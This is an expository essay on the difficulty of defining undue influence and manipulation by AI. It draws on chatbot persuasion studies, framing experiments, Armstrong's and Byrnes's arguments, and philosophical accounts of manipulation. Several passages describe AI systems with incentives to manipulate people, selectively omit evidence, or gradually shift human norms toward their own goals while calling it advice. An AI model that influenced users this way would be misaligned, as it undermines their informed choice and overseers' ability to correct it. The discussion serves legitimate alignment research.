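# Why undue influence by an AI is hard to define and "no influence" is easier

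## Why every answer an AI gives influences someone

Undue influence is influence over what a person believes, wants or does that is unacceptable by whatever standard applies. The phrase comes from the law of contracts and inheritance, where a court may set aside an agreement or a will because one person improperly pressed another into making it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) would like to require that systems that answer questions and give advice not influence their users unduly, but that requirement is hard to define precisely. Some designers have therefore proposed requiring instead that the system not influence people at all, or at least not aim to.

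"Influence" here means any difference that an AI's output makes to what a person believes, wants or does. The word does not imply blame, since a correct weather forecast influences everyone who takes an umbrella because of it. "Manipulation" usually means undue influence without force or open threat, though its exact definition is disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion by honest argument, but researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice. "Impact" is broader and covers any difference an AI makes to the world, including to people.

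### Ordinary answers move opinions

An AI can change minds without being told to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people to four groups. Three groups talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The fourth recorded a short statement of their views without talking to an AI. Everyone marked their position on an 11-point scale before and after. When the researchers told the model to hold that feminism has not gone far enough, opinions ended 0.96 points further in that direction than in the group without an AI. The opposite instruction moved opinions 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned stance, the model still shifted opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = .011). This shift is small and comes from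 one model and one topic, so its direction may reflect the available arguments on feminism more than how chatbots behave in general.

Newer models had effects of the same kind on a wider range of questions. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six chatbots. About three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and energy, while the rest talked about travel. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone, but about 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers to questions on American politics moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though part of that movement must come from people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer the same question twice.

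Tone and length matter as well as content. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to rate how strongly they believed a series of statements, showed them an AI's response, and asked again. The responses varied in detail and confidence. Detailed, moderately confident responses were associated with the largest overall changes in belief, while very confident ones changed the strength of people's beliefs but reversed fewer of them. The experiment compared answers with one another and not with no answer, so it cannot show an answer's total influence. It does show that an AI has no neutral way of speaking, because every answer has some level of detail and some tone.

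### Silence has effects too

Limiting an AI to answering questions doesn't stop it from influencing people. Researchers call such an AI an "oracle". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suppose that engineers have sealed an oracle off from the world perfectly, and point out that it can still affect the world through its answers. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) note that, physically, everything an AI does or doesn't do changes the future to some degree, and the changes compound over time. They add that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy or the later development of AI.

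Armstrong's essay *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* illustrates the problem with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 saw a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles and decided not to pass it to his superiors. In the example, Petrov has an AI butler, and what he eats for breakfast will affect his decision. The butler must either serve him something or let him go hungry, and hunger has its own effects, so the butler influences Petrov even if it refuses to act.

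Whether an AI's silence counts as influence depends on the baseline, which is the situation it is compared with. A common baseline is the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. Silence makes no difference relative to this baseline because the two are the same, and no other behaviour is guaranteed to make no difference. But if the baseline is that somebody else answers the question, the same silence may make a great deal of difference.

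### A breakfast that decides an election

Some influence is unavoidable, and a rule against only large effects could still forbid harmless acts. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter before a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election, but nobody would say that the AI did anything wrong. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast shouldn't even count as high impact, because any number of trifles could have swung such a close vote. They conclude that a measure of impact should be based on the changes that one could have predicted beforehand.

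Now suppose the AI foresees the result and serves apricots in order to get Alice elected. The meal, the vote and the winner are the same as before, but most people would object. Armstrong makes the same change to the example of Petrov's morning. If some entity gives Petrov porridge in order to determine his decision, Armstrong classes that as manipulation.

This contrast leads to two different requirements. A no-effect condition requires some chosen quantity to be the same as it would have been under the baseline. A no-aim condition lets the AI affect people, and even know how it will affect them, as long as it does not choose its output in order to produce that effect. One such proposal is the counterfactual oracle, which picks its answers as if nobody would ever read them.

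### One equality against one rule

A no-effect condition fits on a single line. It needs a quantity V, such as a person's vote or choice of treatment, a baseline, and an equality:

P(V | output) = P(V | baseline)

The left side is the probability that V takes a particular value given the AI's output, and the right side is the probability of that same value given the baseline. The two must be equal for every value V can take. A requirement that compares what happens with what would have happened under a baseline is a counterfactual condition. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the baseline is that the AI was never turned on, and V is a very long list of facts about the world, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Somebody has to choose which facts go on the list, because a world with a running AI can never match a world without one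 in every detail.

"No undue influence" needs a quantity and a baseline too, if it is to say what has changed. It then needs a further ingredient, because it has to let some changes through. There must be a rule, which one may call J, that takes an output, the change it makes to V and the relevant circumstances, and returns one of two verdicts:

J(output, change in V, circumstances) = acceptable or unacceptable

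Once V and the baseline are fixed, a person with no opinion about Alice, Bob or feminism can test the equality by comparing two groups, much as the chatbot experiments did. To sort the differences into good and bad, that person would need a standard from somewhere else, because the two probabilities do not supply J.

In *DeliberationBench*, a control group was enough to establish that the chatbots had influenced people, but Hewitt and colleagues needed an outside standard to judge that influence. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it, questions experts and then answers the same questions again. The chatbots tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, which the researchers treat as provisional evidence that the influence was desirable. They also concede that somebody has to select the reading material,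 and that the standard has its roots in Western liberal democracy. A critic who rejects the standard could accept all the measurements and still dispute that the influence was desirable.

The equality is easier only in the sense that it is easier to state. Meeting it is another matter, as a small example shows.

### The patient and the adviser

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a patient is deciding whether to have surgery. An AI adviser can tell her one of three things or say nothing. V is whether she chooses surgery, and the baseline is the adviser's silence.

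| What the adviser says | Probability that she chooses surgery | Change from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0 |
| The true success rate | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| The same rate, put as a death rate | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| A false success rate | 0.70 | +0.30 |

Only silence satisfies the equality. The condition rules out both the lie and the true success rate because both change the probability. Allowing small changes does not help. If the adviser may move the probability by up to 0.20, the death rate is allowed but the true success rate is not. If the limit rises to 0.30, the true success rate is allowed, but so is the lie. No limit on the size of the effect can separate the two, because their effects are the same size.

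A rule against false statements would prohibit the lie, but it would not settle what to do about the two true statements. They report the same fact, yet they lead to probabilities 0.40 apart, one above and one below what the patient's probability would have been if the adviser had said nothing. The adviser cannot tell her the fact without phrasing it somehow. Giving her both versions is possible, but that is a fourth message with its own probability.

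Real patients and doctors respond to phrasing this way. McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% in the original study chose surgery when given survival figures and 58% when given death figures. When they repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, the gap was wider, at 81.3% and 20.0%.

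The death figures were cumulative. Of 100 surgical patients, 10 die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. According to Macchi and Zulato, some students added these numbers, got 108 deaths among 100 patients, and turned against surgery. When the researchers listed the deaths in each period separately, so that the numbers did add up, the framing effect disappeared. So at least part of the apparent effect of describing outcomes as deaths may be misunderstanding, which a careful adviser could prevent. But the adviser would still have to pick a format, and the formats led to different choices.

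*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* recounts how the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from findings like these that somebody must decide how to frame options, since nobody can present them without framing them. The paper disputes a premise that often accompanies this argument, that people are irrational if they respond differently to two logically equivalent statements. If that objection is right, a patient who reacts to the phrasing is not necessarily making a mistake, and it is less obvious that influence through phrasing is undue.

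### Where the rule might come from

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write J, and what it would have to include. One position is that any adequate rule must be value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply it without judging what is good or what matters. A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay argues that every action of an AI will influence the people around it somehow, so calling some of that influence manipulation means choosing which changes in their behaviour matter.

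Other researchers judge influence by how it works instead of by its outcome. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. By that definition, deliberately giving a patient a false success rate for surgery is manipulative whether or not the surgery would be good for them. An older approach is to have no general formula and let people judge each case on its facts, as courts do when they decide whether a will was freely made.

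Designers who prefer "no influence" hope to avoid relying on J, but they differ over what to hold fixed. Some want the AI to have no important effect on the world, and enforce this with an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the AI's objective in proportion to the difference the AI makes. Others would protect only what people value, and let their beliefs and actions change. Those who favour a no-aim condition accept the effects and try to remove the AI's reason for seeking them. All of these approaches may still require a judgement about what matters, in order to choose V and the baseline. Any rough definition, including J, may also work well enough between people but fail when a capable system searches for outputs that satisfy its wording and defeat its purpose.

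## The view that undue influence cannot be defined without human values

Stuart Armstrong used to think that one could define manipulation without first working out what people value, but he now doubts it. His doubt matters most for value learning, in which an AI tries to find out what people want by watching and questioning them. Such an AI can also change people, and so change the answers it gets. Designers would like to forbid this before the learning starts, but they cannot if the ban depends on knowing what people value, which the AI has yet to learn.

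Armstrong gives two reasons an AI might manipulate people. It may need them to do something before it can reach its goal, or its goal may concern their states of mind, which it would then have reason to change directly. Good intentions don't remove these reasons, since even a friendly AI would at least want people to be happy rather than miserable. Armstrong therefore expects most designs, friendly or not, to have some incentive to manipulate. A ban on manipulation would have to work while still letting the AI explain things.

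### Explaining and manipulating use the same methods

Suppose an AI with only good intentions wants to explain something important to someone who knows far less about it. It has to simplify, so it will leave out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, stress the points that help the listener follow, and play down the ones that would only confuse them. A clever manipulator does the same things, so a rule that forbade these techniques would also forbid teaching.

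Requiring the truth doesn't separate the two either. A manipulator can pick which true statements to make, and Armstrong adds that even someone who tells the whole truth can manipulate by choosing the order. Like the phrasing of survival figures, order can change a decision without changing the facts.

Armstrong thinks the remaining difference between explanation and manipulation is the result, since only explanation leaves the listener with a better understanding of the situation. But understanding is hard to measure. And if designers reward an AI whenever its listeners reach a certain understanding, they give it a reason to produce a particular state of mind by whatever means work, which is the kind of incentive they wanted to remove. The criterion also departs from ordinary usage, because people usually call something manipulation because of the means used, not the result.

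Armstrong thinks extreme manipulation differs from explanation, even though no boundary divides them. He suggests some partial remedies that do not require one.

### Better beliefs, worse choice

One commenter replied that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation, because a person can understand the world better and still make a worse decision. In the commenter's example, a person must choose between two options and is too optimistic about both.

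| | First option | Second option | What the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1/2 | 2/3 | |
| Estimate at the start | 1 | 2 | Second, worth 2/3 |
| Estimate after evidence about the second option only | 1 | 2/3 | First, worth 1/2 |

At the start, the person overestimates both options but ranks them correctly. An adviser then shows them a lot of honest evidence about the second option and none about the first. Their estimate of the second falls from 2 to its true value of 2/3, while their estimate of the first stays at 1. They switch to the first option and lose 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Yet their estimates are more accurate overall, because the error for the second option has fallen from 4/3 to 0 and the error for the first is still 1/2.

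A small amount of evidence is enough to cause the switch. The commenter treats the person as a Bayesian, someone who revises estimates according to the rules of probability, and gives each starting estimate a standard deviation of 1. If observations of the second option have the same standard deviation and average 2/3, then after n observations the person's estimate is (2 + 2n/3)/(1 + n). This equals 1 after three observations and falls below 1 after the fourth.

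The person would also have welcomed the evidence. From their point of view, learning the true value of the second option can only help, since they will keep that option if it is worth more than 1 and switch if it is not. Given their starting beliefs, they would expect to gain about 0.08 from being able to switch. But the adviser, who knows both true values, can foresee a loss of about 0.17.

Another reader had suggested a fix that fails because of this gap. An AI would choose what information to give people by its "value of information", meaning how much they should expect learning it to improve their decisions. The first commenter pointed out that this quantity is never negative from the listener's own point of view, so it cannot identify true information that will hurt them. Measuring the actual benefit instead would misclassify other cases. If someone tells a friend a sad truth that only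 makes the friend sadder, the friend is worse off, but most people would not call that manipulation. The commenter would call the two-option case manipulation if the adviser did it intentionally.

A rule that required evidence about every option would solve this case, because the person would then estimate 1/2 and 2/3 and choose correctly. The rule is easy to follow with two options, but an adviser explaining a medical history or a national budget has to leave out most of the evidence, and how much is enough depends on which mistakes would harm the listener most. In the example, the reader can tell that the person switched to the worse option only because each option is assigned a true value. The example therefore also supports Armstrong by showing that recognising the harm requires already knowing what is good for the person.

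### Teachers and examinations

Another reader objected that Armstrong's argument seems to make every teacher a manipulator, since teachers also want their students to end up in a particular state of mind. The reader added that teachers measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He does not deny that people can tell teaching from indoctrination, but he thinks they rely partly on their own values to do so.

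The reader objected that facts do not depend on anyone's values, so an AI might share them by a neutral method, such as telling each listener the facts they would find most surprising. The reader also borrowed an idea from computer security, where listing what a program may do is usually safer than listing everything it may not. Designers could try to define explanation and permit only that, rather than define every improper kind of influence.

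Others replied that no mind can hold every truth, so some goal has to guide which truths are selected. Armstrong added that understanding changes people's values as well as their beliefs. He thinks people who learn more tend to become more individualistic and less respectful of traditional practices and group identities. He mostly welcomes these changes but understands why others would object. He thinks explanation can be defined, but is not confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can be.

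A devout examiner and an atheist examiner would give the same marks in a mathematics exam, so measuring understanding of a given subject need not involve contested values. They may still disagree about whether a child should study a subject that is likely to weaken the child's faith. A definition of explanation would help with measuring understanding, but it would not settle what the child should study.

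Armstrong wrote, however, that concepts such as manipulation depend partly on human values but do not need a full account of them. He agreed with a reader who suggested starting from an imprecise model of what a person approves of and using it to restrict what the AI says. The reader thought false understanding was the easier problem, since one could test whether a person's predictions come true. It is harder to detect an AI that shifts the balance among a person's competing desires, which it might do just by drawing attention to some of them, or even by asking the person what they want.

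### Goals that are not yet settled

The person in the two-option example had something definite to lose, but real people often do not know what they want. In May 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, used this fact to make a more pessimistic argument than Armstrong's in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Armstrong doubts that manipulation can be defined without human values. Byrnes thinks that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, so they are a poor standard for judging whether someone has changed them improperly.

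Suppose someone has no settled view on whether to have children, and a long conversation with a friend leaves them wanting a large family. If they had wanted this all along, one could say the friend helped them see it. If they had firmly wanted the opposite, one might suspect the friend of pressuring them. But they had no earlier goal to compare the new one with. One could ask what they would have wanted after unlimited reflection, though Byrnes is unsure that such reflection would have a definite result.

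People nevertheless talk as if they could tell good influence from bad, and Byrnes tries to explain how. His explanation draws on his earlier essays about how people picture themselves, and it is a theory of intuition, not an experimental finding. It starts with the surprise people feel because they cannot predict in detail what a living thing will do. They treat this unpredictability as a property of the thing itself. When they can predict the outcome but not the steps, they say the thing wants the outcome. For example, someone watching a friend drink coffee can predict the sip but not each movement of the friend's hand.

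According to Byrnes, people in mainstream Western culture apply the same idea to themselves. They picture a self that wants things and makes choices, with nothing earlier causing its wants. They therefore feel less free when someone explains their choices by earlier causes. For example, a hungry man who learns that his empty stomach is releasing the hormone ghrelin may feel that the hormone is partly controlling him.

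The everyday idea of manipulation follows from this picture. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, treating the person who pressed it as his instrument. But Bob's wishes have causes too, and so do his victim's. If every will has earlier causes, no chain of causes starts with a will, as this picture says it should. Byrnes calls this ontology (a set of assumptions about what exists) "messed-up" because it includes a kind of will that he thinks doesn't exist.

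### Praise, blame and the search for a "True Name"

Byrnes adds that "counsel" and "manipulation" often differ only in whether the speaker approves. People who get good at changing what others want usually say that they inspire or lead, not that they manipulate, and books that teach the skill have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. He thinks the approval should be judged beforehand, because a successfully brainwashed person would be glad of it afterwards.

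Approval cannot be the whole meaning of the words, because a woman may admit that she manipulated her father into seeing a doctor and still think she was right to do it. Byrnes treats approval as one dimension of the concept, alongside the intuitions about free will. He thinks the two reinforce each other, because people tend to see desires they like as their own and desires they dislike as intrusions.

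None of this would matter much if researchers could replace the everyday concept with a precise one. Byrnes calls such a replacement a "True Name", a term he takes from the AI researcher John Wentworth. He means a definition exact enough to survive both specification gaming and an ontological crisis. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. In an ontological crisis, a system learns so much about the world that the concepts in its old goals no longer refer to anything.

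Some everyday concepts clearly pass, or could. Byrnes cannot define a sock mathematically, but he is almost certain that a definition is possible, because socks are real. Many intuitive ideas about physics also correspond, at least roughly, to quantities that physicists can define. He reviews the proposals he knows of for defining manipulation this way and finds none that solves his problem. He currently guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or none useful for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He guesses the same about empowerment and about corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

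### Why better prediction might weaken the concept

A confused concept can still be useful, and people with confused ideas about free will often help one another without manipulating anyone. Byrnes takes this objection seriously and compares such ideas to the way the moon seems to follow a person walking at night. A NASA engineer can have that impression every evening and still plot a correct course to the moon, because she does not use it in her calculations.

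The comparison worries him when he applies it to AI. A system that gets better at predicting people would, like the engineer, plan with its accurate model instead of the intuitive one. The accurate model would represent people as systems that respond to what happens to them, while "manipulation" is a concept from the intuitive model. Someone balancing a pile of rocks does not ask whether the rocks are making their own choice. Byrnes fears that an AI with a strong goal and a weaker wish to respect social norms would gradually shift the norms towards its goal, while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

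This part of the argument is speculative. It concerns brain-like AI with general abilities, which nobody has yet built, and Byrnes declines to say whether it applies to today's language models. He also allows that an early system might keep human intuitions about free will for long enough to do a lot of good. An accurate model of small parts does not always make a larger concept useless. Meteorologists explain storms by the movement of air and water, but they still find the concept of a storm useful. The argument depends on whether the concept of manipulation would also remain useful, and the replies to Byrnes mostly try to show that it would.

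### Failed attempts and the parts of a mind

The reader whose question had prompted Armstrong's argument replied that the failure of some naive definitions does not prove that no definition exists. The definition might be too complicated for anyone to grasp, or people might be using one word for several conflicting ideas. The same logic applies to Byrnes's survey, and he presents his conclusion as a guess. But the reply is little help to a designer, who needs an actual definition.

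Wentworth gives a positive reason to think there is something to find. He supposes that a general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and assigning each to a part of itself. One part could often do its job better by taking over the others and making them work on it too. If the parts did this freely, the system would never finish anything complicated. So any general intelligence that works must somehow keep its parts from manipulating one another, and Wentworth suspects most would arrive at the same solution. He admits the argument is frustrating because it gives no hint of what that solution is.

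Byrnes first replied that human minds do not have such separate parts. Suppose someone wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wool sweater. Their wish to look nice stays in the background and rules out a hot dryer, which would shrink the sweater. They do not resolve the conflict by ceasing to care how they look. Wentworth answered that he meant a slightly different danger, in which the drying task draws attention away from the other goal without erasing it. People do become so absorbed in one task that they forget what it was for. Byrnes then replied that they later notice the bad result and learn from it. An AI could likewise keep its supervisor's wishes in mind, drop ideas that would offend the supervisor, and learn from its lapses.

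These answers cast more doubt on the idea that the mind has separate parts than on the argument itself. As one commenter noted, a person who needs to buy food may set a reminder but will not consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier at the shop. Whether or not the mind has parts, something keeps each stretch of a person's thinking from working against the rest. Another commenter suggested that a technical account of how this happens would probably also solve corrigibility. Byrnes replied that he had described a direction for research and had no technical plan for corrigibility.

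Wentworth's argument has a different weakness, which is that a rule that prevents conflict between parts of a mind might fail between an AI and a person. A part of a larger system has an assigned task, so it is fairly clear what it would mean for another part to overwrite it, but a person who is still working out what to want has no such task. Byrnes makes a similar point against a proposal that an AI could learn to protect human autonomy by learning to protect its own. An AI that wants paperclips already knows what it wants, so protecting that goal teaches it little about people who are still discovering theirs.

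### Repairing the ordinary concepts

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with Byrnes that the everyday idea of wanting is confused but thinks he rejects too much along with it. In control theory, the branch of engineering that covers devices like thermostats, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero. A thermostat can control for 20 degrees without having an uncaused will, and one can still ask who set it to that temperature. Another commenter similarly described manipulation as getting someone to act against their own wishes and in favour of the manipulator's, whatever wishes turn out to be.

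Byrnes replied that a confused concept can exist beside a precise one that shares many of its features, and that it is pointless to argue over whether the first "really" means the second. He mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in 1984 defended a version of free will compatible with determinism and in a new 2015 preface wrote that perhaps he should have dropped the term. Harms accepted this but maintained that concepts such as corrigibility are coherent and useful once repaired. Potham and Harms (2025) rely on such a concept when they propose AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control the models.

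Byrnes is right that the dispute over words is unproductive, but his reply leaves open whether a concept close to manipulation can be defined precisely. A definition of wanting does not provide such a concept. Turning the dial on a thermostat changes what it controls for, but control theory gives no way to tell which turns are wrong. The definition by wishes has the same gap, since an AI that first changes someone's wishes need not make them act against those wishes. Harms himself acknowledged in 2024 that he did not know how to formally define the difference between counsel and manipulation.

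Harms also disputed a narrower point, Byrnes's claim that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms distinguished terminal goals, which people have for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they adopt as a means to something else. For example, he took a detour on a drive home after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his plan but not what he wanted. Byrnes then noted in the essay that he might have overstated the point. The distinction takes many ordinary facts out of the dispute, but not all of them, because Harms also worries about an AI that could alter his values by telling him one fact after another.

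### Changes that people would accept beforehand

Another commenter proposed judging a change of mind by asking whether the person would have trusted it beforehand. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds, roughly, that people should defer now to the opinions they expect to hold later. They should not, however, defer to opinions they will hold when drunk or after someone has deliberately confused them. The commenter calls a change "legitimate" when the principle applies. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in their desires as legitimate.

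Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a more helpful word than "not manipulative" but denied that it is a True Name. The commenter had likewise expected what makes a change legitimate to be as complex as human value. On this point, the proposal is close to Armstrong's view.

The two-option example also shows how much the test depends on what people know. The person choosing would have trusted honest evidence about the second option, and that evidence led them to the worse choice. They might have trusted it less if they had known that the adviser was deliberately withholding evidence about the first. Consent raises a similar difficulty. One commenter argued that influence is guidance when people agree to it, as in therapy or coaching. Another replied that many people agree to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them, because when they consent they can only predict that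 they will be glad of the result.

### Deception without free will

The most direct challenge to Byrnes's account of free will came from a commenter who defined deception without assuming an uncaused will. In this definition, a person H and an AI A each have preferences. A deceives H when A tells H something false or only partly true, this predictably gives H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A's preferences.

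Byrnes answered that assumptions about free will shape the concept even when an example does not mention them. He also thought the essay already covered the case where it discusses AIs that try to influence what people end up wanting and observers who judge an interaction as good or bad. The commenter disagreed that either discussion matched the definition, and seems right, since the definition is about beliefs and involves no judge. Byrnes then explained that his account of free will was meant to set the stage by showing that manipulation, unlike a sock, might lack a definition. His main argument, he said, was his survey of proposals. This makes his position easier to defend but weaker. People can reject his theory of free will and still accept that nobody has a definition, but the theory no longer gives them much reason to think that nobody ever will.

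The commenter's definition is useful because it counts a lie as deception without requiring a judgment about whether the resulting choice is good for the listener. It may also cover the two-option example. The adviser makes neither estimate worse, but the one-sided evidence gives the person a new false belief that the first option is better. If such evidence counts as only partly true, and the switch serves the adviser's preferences, then it is deception under the definition. But deception is only one part of manipulation. The definition takes H's preferences as given, so it does not apply when A changes them.

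A further suggestion, which Byrnes did not answer, tries to cover those cases too. An AI that wants a world full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each listener so that all of them end up wanting pink ponies, even those who hate horses. An observer could predict the outcome without knowing who the listener is, whereas if the AI were giving counsel, the outcome would depend on what the listener was like. The commenter who proposed this test admits that "depends" needs a better definition, since an AI could let listeners lean towards ponies or mermaids and then manipulate them the rest of the way. The test also works less well for subjects like arithmetic, where a good teacher brings every pupil to the same answer and nobody considers that a fault.

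## The view that manipulation can be recognised by how it works

The pink-pony test evaluates influence by its outcome for the listeners. Philosophers who write about manipulation more often look at the means the influencer used. If the means alone determine whether something is manipulation, people could recognise it without first agreeing on what is good for the person being influenced. An AI could then follow a rule against manipulation before learning anyone's values.

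There are good reasons to think that the means of influence matter. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants false clues until Othello believes that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Michael Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* considers a version in which she actually has been unfaithful. Othello's belief is then true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. Manipulation can still be objectionable when its results are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of Irving, who manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find a way that didn't involve manipulation.

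The entry therefore separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood gave a reason for keeping them separate. If "manipulation" just meant wrongful influence, calling an act manipulative would only condemn it. Wood wanted the word to describe objective facts that could justify the condemnation.

Looking at how influence works also answers the argument that framing cannot be manipulative because it is unavoidable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a job rival out of the door. Likewise, a doctor has to phrase a survival rate somehow, but that does not entitle her to pick the phrasing that gets the decision she wants.

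### Influence that bypasses reason

The simplest way to define manipulation by how it works is as influence that changes behaviour without engaging the person's capacity to reason. This fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a hidden message makes viewers go out and buy a drink without thinking, but it fits little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use to change Tonya's mind, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and threats to sulk. People would ordinarily call most of these manipulation, but Tonya can still reason while Irving uses any of them.

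A weaker version is that manipulation is hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers framing effects and misdirection but misses nagging, which is easy to notice. Radim Belohrad suggested that the hidden part is the manipulator's intention. That fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone does not hide what they want.

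In another version, manipulation means bringing non-rational influences into a person's deliberation. This covers nagging and guilt, but it also covers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which few people would call manipulative even when they give the viewer no new information. Someone might reply that fear is a reasonable response to lung cancer, so the pictures do appeal to reason. But then anyone applying the definition has to decide which emotions are reasonable responses to what, and that requires a value judgement.

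Massimo Renzo's 2025 account does not require manipulation to bypass reason. On his view, a manipulator uses the target's ability to respond to reasons while intentionally causing them to respond badly. Iago's plan, for instance, depends on Othello drawing conclusions from evidence. But reasons of different kinds can conflict. Suppose an employee has a moral reason to report a fraud and a prudential reason to keep quiet. An adviser who stirs her into reporting it helps her respond to the first reason and hinders her from responding to the second. Judging whether she has responded badly requires deciding which reason she should have acted on.

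### Tricks and omissions

A second group of philosophers treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago fits this account well, since he gives Othello a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion and an irrational rage. Honest peer pressure does not fit, because teenagers who tell a friend that they will think less of him unless he smokes, and mean it, have not tricked him.

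Facts can show that a belief is false, but not how guilty someone should feel about missing a family dinner. Claudia Mills avoided this difficulty by requiring that the manipulator know the reasons they offer are bad. Observers then only need to find out what the manipulator thinks. On this view, a fanatic who frightens people with dangers he believes are real is not manipulating them. An AI could manipulate people only if it had standards of its own to violate.

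Trickery does not have to involve anything false. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. The one-sided evidence in the two-option example would withstand it, because its only flaw is what the adviser left out.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, tries to define when leaving out facts is manipulative. In the paper's example, Anna wants to persuade Bob of her pro-choice view of abortion. She knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against it. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she deliberately leaves them out. Everything she says is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey argues that she still manipulates Bob unless he has a compelling reason to expect such omissions. He would have one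 if she were a salesperson or a politician, since people expect them to present a one-sided case. Breakey would not call it manipulation if she had left the facts out only to save time.

This definition measures relevance by what Anna thinks Bob would find important. Nobody has to decide whether the facts are actually relevant to abortion, so people who disagree about abortion could still agree that she manipulated him. Borderline cases are harder to judge. Breakey lets Anna lead with her best points when time is short, but thinks that a long discussion eventually gives her time for the rest. An AI that will talk for as long as its user likes can rarely claim that it ran out of time. Breakey also thinks that nobody could expect a scientist to bring up pseudoscience, but this exception works only if both sides agree on what counts as pseudoscience.

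### Pressure short of force

In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a case of pressure without trickery. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her co-authors count this as manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion. The view that manipulation is pressure covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it leaves out Iago, who deceives Othello without pressing him. Most defenders of this view therefore claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

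Even that claim looks too broad. A woman who truthfully tells her brother that she will be hurt if he misses her wedding has made staying away less appealing to him, and few people would call that manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver narrow the account by adding that a manipulator is no longer trying in good faith to convince the other person. They say pressure becomes coercion when no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist it. Where that boundary falls depends on how much pressure one thinks people ought to withstand.

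Joel Rudinow joined the two ideas in 1978 by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers more cases, but it does not explain why both count as manipulation. Noggle offered an explanation in 2025, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Mistake Account. On this view, all manipulation works by causing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty mental state, and pressure produces a choice against the person's own better judgement. If Tonya gives in to nagging while still thinking she should refuse, she has made a mistake by her own standards, so an observer does not need to apply any others. But some people who give in to pressure do not act against their own judgement. The doctor's patient may have sensibly concluded that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking the drug.

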